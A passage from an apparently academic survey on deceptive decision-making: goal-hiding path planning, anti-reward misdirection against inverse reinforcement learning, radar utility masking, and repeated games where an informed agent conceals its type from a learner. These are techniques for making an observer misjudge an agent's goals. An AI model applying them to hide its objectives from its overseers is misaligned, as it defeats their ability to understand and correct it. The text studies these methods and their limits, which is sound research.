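The grid has two goals and predictable moves. Ornik and Topcu proposed a more general formulation in *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018), and Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, set it out as a deceptive Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions, transition rule and true reward function, along with three additions:

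- a set of candidate reward functions, which contains the true one and at least one false one;
- the learner's belief, usually a probability for each candidate;
- a belief-induced reward, L(s, a, s′, b), which depends on the agent's move from state s to state s′ and also on the learner's belief b.

The agent maximises the expected total of L, with later rewards counting for less. In one of Ornik and Topcu's examples, the agent collects a reward for being in a certain place only if the learner believes the agent is elsewhere.

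The general definition leaves L open. Liu and colleagues suggest a weighted sum,

L = (1 − ω) · r + ω · d

where r is the ordinary reward, d measures deception and ω, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of deception. On the grid, let r be −1 for each step and let d be the learner's belief in the decoy minus its belief in the true goal. Over the whole route, the feint earns about 5.3 more in d than going straight up, and costs 2 more in steps. It is therefore the better of the two routes once ω exceeds about 0.27.

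If ω is above one half and the agent does not discount the future, its best plan is never to reach its goal, because each step near the decoy adds nearly ω to its objective and subtracts only 1 − ω. The weight must therefore be set carefully, and Liu and colleagues point out that rewards and deception scores may also differ greatly in scale. The plan is also optimal only against the learner that the agent assumes, and it may not deceive a real learner that draws conclusions differently.

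### Ambiguous and irrational routes

Liu and colleagues use two simpler methods that don't require choosing ω. Both first compute the value of every action under each candidate reward function, assuming the agent sincerely pursues that candidate. The difference in value between the best available action and the chosen action corresponds to the wasted steps in the grid example.

Their ambiguity method works as follows at each step.

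1. Discard the actions that make no progress towards the true goal.
2. For each remaining action, work out the probabilities that the learner would give to the candidates after seeing it.
3. Take the action that leaves those probabilities most evenly spread, as measured by their entropy.

At the start of the grid example, a step up leaves the entropy at 1 bit, the maximum for two goals. A step right would reduce it to 0.53 bits, and a step left fails the progress test. The method therefore finds the free route but can never produce the feint. With three or more goals, trying to keep all of them plausible makes the agent zigzag, so the method drops a decoy from the calculation once the agent would move away from it.

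The irrationality method instead favours routes that make little sense for any candidate. It adds a measure of irrationality to the value of each action, weighted from 0 (honest behaviour) to 1.

The researchers tested both methods on 40 path-planning maps and on the video game Pacman, against a learner that compared the observed route with the best route to each goal. On the score used in the table above, the honest agent averaged −0.24 and the ambiguity agent −0.16. Agents using the irrationality method averaged −0.13 with a weight of 0.3 and −0.009 with a higher weight, which the researchers give as 0.5 in one place and 0.6 in another. All the differences from the honest agent were statistically significant, but every score was below zero, which means that, averaged over the route, the learner still gave the true goal more probability than the most likely decoy. The irrational routes were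 also longer, and with the higher weight some were more than four times as long as the honest one. The ambiguity agent took shorter routes than either irrational agent.

These tests assume that the agent can compute accurate values, which is easy if it knows the transition rule. Lewis and Miller found that the ambiguity method breaks down when the agent has to learn the values by trial and error. A separate honest learner is trained for each candidate goal, and these learners gain experience of the direct routes. The ambiguous route runs between the direct ones, through places the learners have seldom visited, so the agent's value estimates are poor there.

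Their replacement, the deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM), trains all the candidate policies together and moves by the deceptive rule during training. It starts with a lot of randomness and gradually reduces it, and every candidate policy learns from every move. On the same 40 maps, DEAM's routes to the goal were 1.1 times as long as the shortest route, compared with 1.6 times for the older method trained by trial and error. DEAM hid the goal about as well as a version of the ambiguity method that knew the transition rule. It needs a strict progress test. When Lewis and Miller relaxed the test, the agent drifted between the candidate goals without reaching the true one, like the hovering agent on the grid.

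Lewis and Miller also tested how much the deception helped against a pirate that tries to reach the true goal first and capture the agent there. On the grid maps, the pirate caught the honest agent in 64.5 per cent of trials and DEAM in 54.0 per cent. It caught the version of the ambiguity method that knew the transition rule in 57.1 per cent, and the version trained by trial and error in 79.5 per cent. They had expected a bigger improvement over honesty. Some deceptive moves lowered the pirate's confidence in the true goal without changing its best guess, so the agent lost time without diverting the pirate. Others drew the pirate towards a decoy that was on the pirate's way to the true goal.

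### Learners that watch many runs

In all these examples the deception ends when the agent arrives, because the learner then sees its destination. An agent that makes the same journey every day needs to distort the pattern of its behaviour over many runs.

*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proves that one common way of randomising behaviour to hide a goal still reveals the agent's preferences. The method chooses the most random policy that still earns a set minimum reward. The paper shows that the resulting policy is a softmax policy for the true reward function multiplied by a constant, which amounts to reducing α in the Bayesian IRL formula. A coffee lover with α = 0.1 instead of 1 would walk to the café with probability 0.52 instead of 0.73, and a learner that watched for enough mornings would still see which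 option the coffee lover preferred.

A learner that fits a softmax model to the agent's exact frequencies of behaviour recovers a reward function that ranks every policy in the same order as the true one. This holds whenever the agent's minimum reward is above what a purely random policy would earn. In the researchers' experiments, after watching only ten runs, the learner could find a policy that earned nearly the maximum under the agent's true reward function, even when the agent had accepted a low minimum and randomised heavily.

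Chirra and colleagues propose misleading the learner instead. The agent maximises an "anti-reward", which gives high values to behaviour unlike its best policy, while keeping its true reward above the minimum. They compared this with an existing method that adds random noise during training, using the correlation between the true rewards and those the learner inferred. With an anti-reward based on whole courses of action, the correlation was 0.03 in a simulated world of rooms and 0.05 in one of frozen lakes, compared with 0.09 and 0.11 for the noise method. On randomly generated problems the two were almost equal, at 0.30 and 0.31. An anti-reward based on how often the agent visited each state did worse than noise in all three settings, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.67. Misdirection can therefore protect the reward function better than noise, but the margin was small and depended on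 a good choice of anti-reward.

Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, give the agent control over how much reward it sacrifices. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, x(s, a), which is the expected number of times the policy will take action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The total reward is then the sum of r(s, a) · x(s, a). IRL algorithms infer rewards from these same frequencies, so the agent can mislead them by changing x. Kim and colleagues add a penalty or bonus to the total reward, with a weight β, in one of three ways:

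- diversionary deception adds β times the squared distance between x and the best honest policy, x*, so that the learner draws some wrong conclusion;
- targeted deception subtracts β times the squared distance between x and a false pattern chosen in advance, so that the learner draws a particular wrong conclusion;
- equivocal deception subtracts β times the squared difference between visits to the real goals and visits to the decoys, so that the learner finds both equally plausible.

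They also prove limits on the reward lost. In the diversionary case, the agent could keep to x*, which earns the full reward and no bonus. Any policy it prefers must earn a bonus that makes up for the lost reward, so the loss cannot exceed β times the squared distance from x*. For equivocal deception, the loss is at most β times the squared difference between visits to real goals and to decoys under the honest policy. If the honest policy already visits both equally often, the agent loses no reward by deceiving, much as when it goes straight up on the grid.

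Their test network has five machines, some real and the rest decoys. Each machine can be normal, targeted, exploited or breached, and the operator (the agent) can wait, defend it or reset it. An attacker (the learner) watches 500 runs of 500 steps each, uses IRL to infer the operator's rewards, and attacks the machine that seems most important. The table gives the results for two versions of the network against an attacker that used a neural network for IRL.

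| Deception | Weight β | Real machine attacked in 100 runs, honest policy | Real machine attacked in 100 runs, deceptive policy | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 | 98.04% and 99.07% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 99 and 100 | 0 and 0 | 99.95% and 99.90% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 99 and 100 | 36 and 34 | 99.99% and 99.98% |

Under targeted deception, the attacker chose one of the intended decoys every time. The small loss of reward is probably due in part to the test's design. A decoy machine's rewards are only 1 per cent of a real machine's, so the operator can make decoys behave oddly while giving up very little reward. More deception is not always better. In the diversionary case with one real machine, raising β from 0.4 to 0.9 increased the number of successful attacks from 0 to 42 in 100, because the method rewards any departure from honest behaviour,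 whether or not it misleads the attacker.

### Barely passing a test of rationality

*Inverse-inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a different kind of learner, one that asks whether the agent's behaviour is consistent with maximising anything at all. The learner's test comes from the economist Sydney Afriat, and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains it using a shopper who faces different prices on different days. For every pair of days s and k, Afriat's inequalities require

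φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k · (cost of day s's basket at day k's prices − amount spent on day k)

Here φ_k is the value the shopper places on day k's basket, and λ_k is the positive value of an extra unit of money that day. If the shopper could have afforded day s's basket on day k with money to spare, but bought something else, the shopper must value day s's basket less than day k's. The learner looks for numbers φ and λ that satisfy all the inequalities. Afriat's theorem shows that such numbers exist exactly when some utility function (the economist's term for a reward function) that rises with every good explains all the purchases.

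Suppose a shopper has 4 to spend each day. On Monday coffee costs 1 and milk costs 2, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped. A shopper who buys two units of milk on Monday and two of coffee on Tuesday fails the test. On each day the shopper could have bought the other day's basket for only 2, so each basket would have to be worth more to the shopper than the other.

Suppose the shopper values a basket at the amount of coffee multiplied by the amount of milk. The best purchases are two coffees and one milk on Monday, and one coffee and two milks on Tuesday, each with a value of 2. Tuesday's basket would have cost 5 on Monday, so the shopper passes with a margin of 1. A utility function that passes by a wider margin is a more convincing explanation of the data.

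To hide this preference, the shopper could buy 1⅓ units of each good on both days. The budget still balances, but the margin falls to zero, and the learner could equally well conclude that the shopper wants coffee and milk in fixed equal proportions, whatever the prices. This reduces the value of each basket by 11 per cent, from 2 to about 1.78. Moving only halfway, to 1⅔ units of the cheaper good and 1⅙ of the dearer, halves the margin and reduces the value by only 2.8 per cent. Small departures from an optimum lose little value because value is nearly flat around its peak.

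Krishnamurthy turns this into a procedure for hiding a radar's utility function from a hostile target. The radar chooses a masking level η between 0 and 1, then finds the responses that sacrifice the least utility while reducing the margin to at most 1 − η times its honest value. The problem can have several local solutions, so a computer may not find the best one. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry introduced the idea in *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021), and *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022) extended it to learners that use other IRL algorithms.

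Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that wants to hide its resource budget instead. The learner sets the agent's utility function by probing it, observes the responses, and infers the budget with a counterpart of Afriat's test. The agent exceeds its real budget just enough that the real budget passes the learner's test by only a small margin.

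In their simulation, a hostile target (the learner) sends interference to a radar (the agent), which picks the waveform that gives the clearest signal within its power budget. They ran 100 rounds at each of 19 masking levels, from 0.05 to 0.95. The radar had to exceed its budget by more as the masking level rose. The researchers say small violations are enough to cause a large loss of performance for the learner, but they measure that loss by η itself, the reduction in the margin that the radar was asked to achieve. The simulation therefore shows how far the radar must exceed its budget to weaken the evidence, but not how far the target's estimate of the budget would be from the truth.

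Pattanayak and colleagues also give an upper bound on the probability that the masking fails when the radar measures the target's probes with some error. The bound shrinks rapidly as the number of rounds grows. However, it approaches 1, and so guarantees nothing, as the measurement error goes to zero, even though the method achieves its target margin by construction when there is no error.

### The learner that never suspects

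All these methods rely on a learner that does not account for deception. Kim and colleagues leave the case of attackers that expect deception to future work, as do Pattanayak and colleagues. Lewis and Miller list the naive observer as a limitation of their study.

Liu and colleagues tested suspicious learners by showing 69 people partly completed routes and telling them that the traveller might be hiding its destination. Each person estimated the probability of every possible destination for 38 routes. After a quarter of the route, their guesses were close to random, and deceptive routes still misled them on average after three quarters. But people did worse than the naive algorithm even on honest routes. Early on, they tended to give false destinations more probability than the true one, and the researchers suspect that people were looking for deception where there was none. Participants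 had little incentive to try hard, and people are slower than an algorithm at spotting the shortest route, so the study cannot separate the effect of suspicion from ordinary error.

Chirra and colleagues tried two learners designed for an agent that mixes misleading behaviour with rewarding behaviour. Each learner sorts the observed behaviour into clusters and infers the reward from one cluster, chosen either at random or because the agent visited it most. Both did worse than ordinary IRL. However, these are simple rules of thumb, and a learner given the agent's method for choosing its anti-reward could look for traces of that choice.

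On the grid, the feint works only on a learner that takes the agent's behaviour at face value. If the learner knew that this agent always moves away from its goal on its first step, a first step to the left would reveal that the goal was on the right. Going straight up is more robust. Lewis and Miller argue that ambiguous actions work against any observer, because a step that brings the agent equally close to two goals does not distinguish between them. But that also depends on what the agent would have done if it had the other goal. If an agent bound for (−4, 6) would have gone left at once, a suspicious learner that saw the first step up would conclude that the goal was (4, 6).

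## Games in which one side hides its goal

A suspicious learner considers what the agent would have done under each of its possible goals. An agent that expects this takes it into account when choosing how to act, so each side's best plan depends on the other's. Game theorists therefore solve for both plans at once.

Zhang and colleagues' non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a zero-sum version of cooperative IRL. As in cooperative IRL, one party knows the reward parameter θ and the other does not. Their motivating example is network security. An intruder (the agent) may be after payment details or may want to reach a computer that controls physical equipment, and the defender (the learner) has to protect the network while working out which.

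### The agent's calculation

Before play starts, chance draws θ and an initial state from a prior that both sides know. Both see the state, but only the agent sees θ, which stays fixed. In each round the two sides act at the same time and the state changes. The agent receives a reward that depends on θ, the learner loses the same amount, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rounds. Both sides see the actions and the new state, but neither sees the rewards during the game, so the learner cannot infer θ from its own losses.

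Let b(θ) be the learner's probability for type θ, and let π(a | s, θ) be the probability that an agent of type θ takes action a in state s. After seeing a, a learner that knows π updates to

b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) · b(θ) / (the same product summed over every type)

This is the formula from Bayesian IRL, with the agent's actual strategy in place of the softmax rule. If every type takes action a with the same probability, the belief does not change.

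The value v(s, b) is what the agent can expect over the rest of the game when both sides play as well as possible. It satisfies

v(s, b) = max over π, min over δ, of [expected reward this round + γ · expected v(s′, b′)]

where δ is the learner's strategy for the round. The agent's strategy π affects both terms. If each type takes the action that suits it best, the agent earns more now, but the learner's belief moves. Because v is concave in b, spreading the belief out never raises the average value of the rounds to come, and usually lowers it. The agent therefore weighs the immediate gain from using its information against the later cost of having revealed it. Zhang and colleagues prove that someone who starts with any guess for v and applies the right-hand side repeatedly will converge on the true value.

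### Two rounds between a thief and a guard

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with a thief (the agent) and a guard (the learner). In each round, each goes to either a museum or a gallery. The museum is worth θ to the thief and the gallery 1 − θ. The thief gets the full value of the place the thief chooses if the guard is at the other one, and half if the guard is there too.

In their version, θ can be any number from 0 to 1. The arithmetic is easier with two equally likely types, a museum thief with θ = 2/3 and a gallery thief with θ = 1/3. Each type then values its favourite place at 2/3 and the other at 1/3.

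Suppose the guard knows the thief's type. It covers the favourite in both rounds. The thief earns 1/3 a round whether it goes to the guarded favourite or the unguarded alternative, for a total of 2/3.

If the guard does not know the thief's type and flips a coin in the first round, a sincere thief, which goes to its favourite, earns 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, an average of 1/2. The guard concludes that the place visited is the favourite and covers it in the second round, so the thief earns 1/3, for an average total of 5/6. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a guard that has learned from old records that the thief prefers the gallery, although this thief prefers the museum. That guard covers the gallery in both rounds, and the thief earns 2/3 each time, for a total of 4/3.

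The figures 5/6 and 4/3 come from their paper. The 2/3 above and the steps below are new calculations from the same payoffs.

The guard that updates is still a naive learner, because it assumes that the first visit is sincere. Suppose the thief feints by starting at the place it likes less. Against a coin flip it earns 1/3 or 1/6 there, an average of 1/4. The guard then covers the wrong place, and the thief collects 2/3 from its unguarded favourite. The total is 1/4 + 2/3 = 11/12, which is more than 5/6. Sincere play against this guard is therefore not an equilibrium. (A thief that valued the museum at more than 3/4 would not bother to feint, because it would lose too much in the first round.)

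A guard that knows the thief's strategy changes the calculation. Let each type visit its favourite in the first round with probability a. That round brings the thief

a/2 + (1 − a)/4 = (1 + a)/4

After a visit to the museum, the guard's probability that this is a museum thief is a. In the last round the thief has nothing left to hide and goes to its favourite. If a is at least 1/2, the guard covers the place just visited. The thief earns 1/3 if that is its favourite and 2/3 if it is not, for an average of (2 − a)/3. The sum over the two rounds is

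(1 + a)/4 + (2 − a)/3 = 11/12 − a/12

This falls as a rises, so the best value of a that is at least 1/2 is 1/2 itself, which gives 7/8. If a is below 1/2, the guard covers the place the thief did not visit, and the total is 7/12 + 7a/12. This rises to 7/8 at a = 1/2, but a thief that always feints (a = 0) gets only 7/12 from a guard that knows it. The thief therefore does best to choose its first move by a coin flip, whatever its type, which leaves the guard's belief at 1/2.

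With its belief at 1/2, the guard expects to lose 1/2 in the last round whichever place it covers, so it might seem free to choose at random. But if it did, a thief could visit its favourite in both rounds and earn 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. And if the guard always covered the place just visited, the thief could feint and earn 11/12. Let c be the probability that the guard covers the place just visited. A thief that visits its favourite twice earns

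1/2 + 2/3 − c/3

and one that feints earns

1/4 + 2/3 − (1 − c)/3

The two both equal 7/8 when c = 7/8. The guard then covers the place the thief just visited with probability 7/8, although it has learned nothing about the thief's type from the visit. This removes the gain from feinting without making sincerity the better choice.

| Guard | Thief | Thief's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the type | Any best response | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
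| Flips a coin, then trusts the first visit | Sincere | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Flips a coin, then covers the place just visited with probability 7/8 | Flips a coin, then visits its favourite | 7/8 ≈ 0.88 |
| Flips a coin, then trusts the first visit | Feints | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 |
| Relies on outdated records | Sincere | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |

The last row describes a guard whose records are wrong. If the two types are equally likely, a guard that always covers the gallery gives up 4/3 to museum thieves and 2/3 to gallery thieves, or 1 on average, which is still worse for the guard than the equilibrium.

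### The learner's calculation

The recursive formula gives the value of the game and the agent's strategy, but not the learner's strategy. The learner's updated belief b′ depends on π(a | s, θ), the probability that each type would have acted as the agent did, and the learner sees only the action. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, notes the same problem in the theory behind the model, where the learner needs the agent's strategy to compute its own beliefs.

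The learner could compute an equilibrium strategy for the agent and assume that the agent follows it. In the thief game, this gives the guard a belief of 1/2 after any first visit, which is correct in equilibrium and leaves the guard indifferent between the two places. The guard cannot derive 7/8 from this belief, because that number depends on what the thief might have gained by a different first move.

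The remedy is a second game, called the dual game. De Meyer introduced it in 1996, in *Repeated Games, Duality and the Central Limit Theorem*, to compute the uninformed player's optimal strategies. Rosenberg (1998), in *Duality and markovian strategies*, extended it to games whose state changes from round to round, and Zhang and colleagues build on that version. The dual game differs from the original, or primal, game in two ways:

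- the agent chooses its own type, instead of receiving it by chance;
- the agent receives an extra payment ζ(θ), which depends on the type it chose.

The learner keeps the list of numbers ζ, one for each type, and updates it after each round using only the agent's action and the new state, without having to estimate how likely each type is. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the learner chooses its action probabilities for the round together with a new list for every action and state that might follow. They prove that repeating this calculation also converges.

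Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, explain that the right starting value of ζ(θ) is minus the highest payoff type θ could get against the learner's best strategy. After each round, the learner adds the payoff each type would have received by acting as the agent did. If payoffs are discounted, it also rescales the numbers. The numbers therefore track how much more each type can receive before it exceeds that maximum.

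In the thief game, the caps can be 7/8 for both types. Suppose the thief starts at the museum. Against the guard's coin flip, this visit earns a museum thief 1/2 on average and a gallery thief 1/4, which leaves 7/8 − 1/2 = 3/8 for the museum thief and 7/8 − 1/4 = 5/8 for the gallery thief. If the guard covers the museum with probability c in the second round, a museum thief can earn 2/3 − c/3 there, and a gallery thief can earn 1/3 + c/3 at the gallery. The museum thief stays within its cap only if c is at least 7/8, and the gallery thief only if c is at most 7/8. The guard must therefore cover the museum with probability exactly 7/8, which it can work out without knowing how the thief chose its first move.

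(Other caps with the same average also work. For example, the guard could hold museum thieves to 5/6 and gallery thieves to 11/12 by covering the museum with probability 1 after a museum visit and 1/4 after a gallery visit.)

Li and Shamma also keep the calculation small by ignoring the learner's past actions. Both sides can do this because only the agent's actions carry information about its type. For games without a fixed end, Li and Shamma compute a strategy by looking a limited number of rounds ahead, and prove that the loss from this limit shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows.

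### The attack-graph experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on attack graphs, which map how an intruder can work through a computer system. Each node is a condition, such as having access to a machine, and each arrow is an exploit that may lead from one condition to another. In each round, the intruder attempts exploits whose starting conditions it has met, and the defender blocks some exploits for that round. An unblocked exploit succeeds with probability 0.8. The intruder's type determines how much it values each condition, and each attack or block lowers the payoff of the side that makes it.

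The researchers generated 20 random graphs for each size from 6 to 10 nodes. A game on a graph with n nodes lasted n rounds, and the intruder had one of ten possible intents. Each side had up to 676 possible actions even on these small graphs, so the researchers approximated the values by solving linear programs at a limited number of beliefs and ζ lists.

Zhang and colleagues compared their defender, which learned during the game, with one based on multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the rewards of several players from records of equilibrium play. The IRL defender inferred one intent from past attacks and assumed it was correct, but the current intruder generally had a different one. On average, the intruder earned less against the defender that learned during the game. Zhang and colleagues show the size of the difference only in a plot.

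The comparison is between a defender that adapts and one that is confident and usually wrong, much like the guard with outdated records. A third defender that updated its beliefs during the attack but assumed the intruder was sincere would have shown how much the strategic reasoning added. Such reasoning adds little in the thief game, where learning about the current thief reduces the guard's loss from 4/3 to 11/12 even if the thief feints, and allowing for the feint reduces it by only another 1/24.

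Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for the defender's advantage. Learning during the attack gives the attacker more room to mislead, but "the attacker can only deceive for so long", because eventually it has to pursue its true objective and so reveal it. They support this with Rosenberg and Vieille's statement that the informed player "cannot exploit its private information without revealing it, at least to some extent". Much older work on repeated games shows how the two claims differ.

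### The Aumann and Maschler theorem

Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied the dynamics of arms-control negotiations. Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* reprints the resulting papers. In their basic model, two players with opposite interests play the same game repeatedly, and one knows which of several games it is while the other sees only the actions.

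Suppose first that the agent never uses its information, so that all types play alike. The learner's belief stays at the prior p, and the two sides in effect repeat a game whose payoffs are averages over the types. Call its value u(p). The theorem states that when play continues for ever, the value of the game per round is

cav u(p)

the concave envelope of u at p. This is the lowest concave function that is nowhere below u. On a graph of u, it is the line that a string would follow if someone stretched it tightly over the top of the curve.

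In the thief game, let p be the probability of a museum thief. The museum is then worth (1 + p)/3 on average and the gallery (2 − p)/3. If the thief plays the same way whatever its type, its best strategy is to visit the museum with probability (2 − p)/3. This gives the same average payoff wherever the guard goes, and that payoff is

u(p) = (1 + p)(2 − p)/6

The curve u is concave, rising from 1/3 at p = 0 to 3/8 at p = 1/2 and falling back to 1/3 at p = 1. It is therefore its own concave envelope, and a thief that plays forever should never reveal its type. At p = 1/2, the thief flips a coin in every round and earns 3/8 a round on average. If it revealed its type, it would earn 1/3 a round from then on.

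In other games the agent does best to reveal its goal immediately. One of Renault's examples can be described with a courier (the agent) and an ambusher (the learner). Each day the courier takes the north road or the south road, and the ambusher waits on one of them. One type of courier is always safe in the north and loses 1 if it meets the ambusher in the south. The other type is always safe in the south and loses 1 if it meets the ambusher in the north. If both types play alike, the courier loses p(1 − p) a round on average, so u(p) = −p(1 − p). This curve is below zero except at its ends, and the string stretched over it lies flat at 0. Each type does best to take its safe road every day. The ambusher soon learns which type it faces, but cannot make the courier lose anything on that road.

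In games between these cases, the agent should reveal part of what it knows. In another of Renault's examples, the state is equally likely to be A or B, the agent chooses top or bottom, and the learner chooses left, middle or right. If the learner chooses left, it loses 4 in state A and nothing in state B, and the reverse if it chooses middle. If it chooses right, it loses 2 when the agent's action matches the state (top for A, bottom for B) and gains 2 otherwise.

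If the agent reveals the state, the learner picks whichever of left and middle loses it nothing. If the agent reveals nothing, the learner can play right and lose nothing on average. Either way, the agent earns 0 in the long run. The agent can do better by picking one action at the start, matching the state with probability 3/4, and repeating it forever. After seeing top, the learner gives A a probability of 3/4. It then loses 3 on average by playing left and 1 by playing middle or right, so the agent earns at least 1 a round. On the graph, u is 0 at beliefs of 0, 1/2 and 1 but reaches 1 at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4, and a straight line between those two peaks has a height of 1 at the prior.

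The same construction works in general. The average posterior must equal the prior, but the agent can produce any set of posteriors that meets this condition by choosing how often each type sends each signal. It can therefore guarantee itself a payoff of at least cav u(p) by choosing these frequencies well, sending one signal, and revealing nothing more afterward.

The agent cannot do better than that in the long run. Its information earns something beyond the concealing payoff only in rounds when different types act differently, and in those rounds the learner's belief moves. Beliefs have only so much room to move. With two types, the expected sum of all the squared changes in the learner's probability for one of them is at most p(1 − p), however long the game lasts. The average movement per round must therefore shrink towards zero, and the extra payoff shrinks with it. Renault gives the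 bound

value per round in a game of T rounds ≤ cav u(p) + M · S / √T

where M is the largest payoff in the game, ignoring its sign, and S adds up √(p(1 − p)) over the types, using each type's own prior. In the thief game M is 2/3 and S is 1, so over 100 rounds the value is at most about 0.07 above 3/8.

That argument assumes the learner can compute its beliefs, which requires knowing the agent's strategy. Renault also describes a strategy without this requirement, which Kohlberg found in 1975 using David Blackwell's work on games whose payoffs are lists of numbers. Like the dual game, it keeps an account for every type. In the thief game, the guard records what each type would have earned on average so far from the thief's actual visits. If only one type's average is above 3/8, the guard covers that type's favourite target. If both are, the guard covers the museum with a probability equal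 to the museum thief's share of the total excess over 3/8. The excess shrinks to zero over time, whatever the thief does.

The theorem assumes that both sides care about their long-run average payoff. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends part of it to a wider class of long-run payoffs. The agent can still guarantee the concave envelope, but the learner may be unable to keep the agent from getting more.

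### How long an agent can deceive

These results support Rosenberg and Vieille's statement that an agent that acts on its information reveals some of it, and that in a long game the amount it can still reveal runs out. They do not support the broader remark that an attacker can deceive only for a limited time. The thief can conceal its type for ever and profit from doing so, because it still visits its favourite place half the time and can get what it wants without revealing its type. The courier has no reason to hide anything, even for a day.

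The remark fits Zhang and colleagues' experiment better than games in general. The thief can steal from the same place every day, but an intruder on an attack graph earns the value of each condition only once, on first reaching it. The game ends after at most ten rounds, so an intruder that values one part of the system has to go there before then.

A deadline also changes the thief's strategy. In the last round each thief visits its favourite, since hiding it has no later benefit. With three rounds, a thief does better by revealing a little at the start than by concealing its favourite until the end. Under the same payoffs as before, each type's best first move is to visit its favourite with probability 5/7. Compared with a coin flip, this gains 3/56 in the first round and loses 1/56 over the other two. Renault proves that the value per round never rises with the number of rounds, and in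 the thief game it falls as follows.

| Rounds | Thief's total | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 7/8 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 9/7 | 0.429 |
| Endless | – | 0.375 |

Pursuit games give a clearer example of deception that has to end. In a game that Hexner solved in 1979, an evader (the agent) wants to finish close to a private target, with its pursuer (the learner) far from that target. Both players are penalized by the square of their steering effort, so a last-moment dash would add a large penalty. The evader's best strategy is to move the same way whatever its target until a critical time, then reveal the target completely. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) recovered this solution by computer for two possible targets, with the critical time about halfway through the game. *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*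 (2026) applies the same two phases to a hidden ability instead of a hidden goal, and treats when to reveal it as the agent's main decision.

A player can also reveal information before concealing it. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual roles, so the defender is the one who knows which of two assets is real. At each step, the defender places resources at one asset, while an attacker that can see the placements moves across a four-by-four grid. The defender gains 1 for each placement at the real asset before the attacker reaches either asset, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one. The attacker initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to asset 0 being real.

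The defender makes its first placement at asset 0 with probability 0.71 if asset 0 is real and 0.16 if asset 1 is real. A first placement at asset 0 therefore raises the attacker's probability that asset 0 is real to 0.53. In the line of play that Pan and colleagues follow, the defender then places everything at asset 0, whichever asset is real, until the attacker reaches a fork between the assets, so the attacker's belief stays at 0.53. An attack on asset 0 gives the defender −19 if that asset is real and 1 if it is not. An attack on asset 1 gives the defender −25 if that asset is real and 4 if it is not. At a belief of 0.53, both attacks give the defender about −9.6 on average, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either branch.

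The defender's expected result over the whole game is −16.68, which is 19 per cent better than the −20.6 it would get if everyone knew which asset was real. A defender that always placed resources at the real asset would also get −16.68 against the attacker's equilibrium strategy. But an attacker that knew of this habit could identify the asset from the first placement and push the result back down to −20.6. The defender randomizes its placements, as the thief flips a coin, to keep the learner from adjusting.

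Pan and colleagues object to the scores that route planners use to measure deception, because maximising them can lead to "deception for the sake of deception". In an equilibrium, the agent misleads only where it gains by doing so. For example, *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) makes the problem of the traveller on the grid a zero-sum game against a defender that decides after every step which of two goals to reinforce. The defender no longer follows a fixed rule, so the traveller has to allow for a defender that expects feints.

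### What the games assume

All of these calculations depend on pure conflict. When the players' interests are not fully opposed, a learner may want to reward honesty, and some types of agent may want to identify themselves. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* studies patient players whose interests need not be opposed. In equilibrium, neither type of agent wants to imitate the other, and both players do at least as well as they could guarantee alone. Every equilibrium payoff is close to one that the players can reach by revealing information in a limited number of steps. These games usually have many equilibria, so the theory does not give a single value as it does for the thief and the guard.

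The learner also needs a complete list of possible types. The guard's accounts cap the earnings of museum and gallery thieves at 7/8 but don't limit any other type. A thief that valued the museum at 0.9 and the gallery at 0.1 could visit the museum twice and earn 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.9 × 9/16, or about 1.18. A guard that knew about this thief would have covered the museum both times and lost only 0.9. Longer lists protect the learner better but make the calculation larger. Longer games also make it larger, since the linear program that Pan and colleagues use to find both sides' strategies can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

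Finally, both sides must start from the same prior, and each must know that the other does. The guard's accounts make it fairly robust to a wrong prior, because the 7/8 cap on its loss holds for each type separately. But the guard can miss a chance to lose less. If nine thieves in ten preferred the museum, a guard that knew this would cover the museum in both rounds and lose about 0.73 on average instead of 0.88. The thief can lose more by misjudging the guard. Suppose a gallery thief believes that the guard gives the two types even odds, but the guard expects a museum thief and always covers the museum. The thief could earn 4/3 by taking 2/3 from the unguarded gallery in each round. If it flips a coin in the first round to hide its type, which the guard is not trying to learn, it gives up 1/4 on average.

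## Learners and agents that reason about each other to a limited depth

A thief who hides from a guard that is not looking has misjudged how the guard reasons. Equilibrium analysis leaves out such mistakes. Other models give each party a depth of mentalising, which is the number of layers of "I think that you think" it can work through. One party can then predict its opponent better than the opponent predicts it, and can use this advantage to deceive.

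### Planning around another party's beliefs

Most of these models use the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011; first published in 2005). The process extends an older model of a single agent that cannot see the state of the world and has to act on probabilities.

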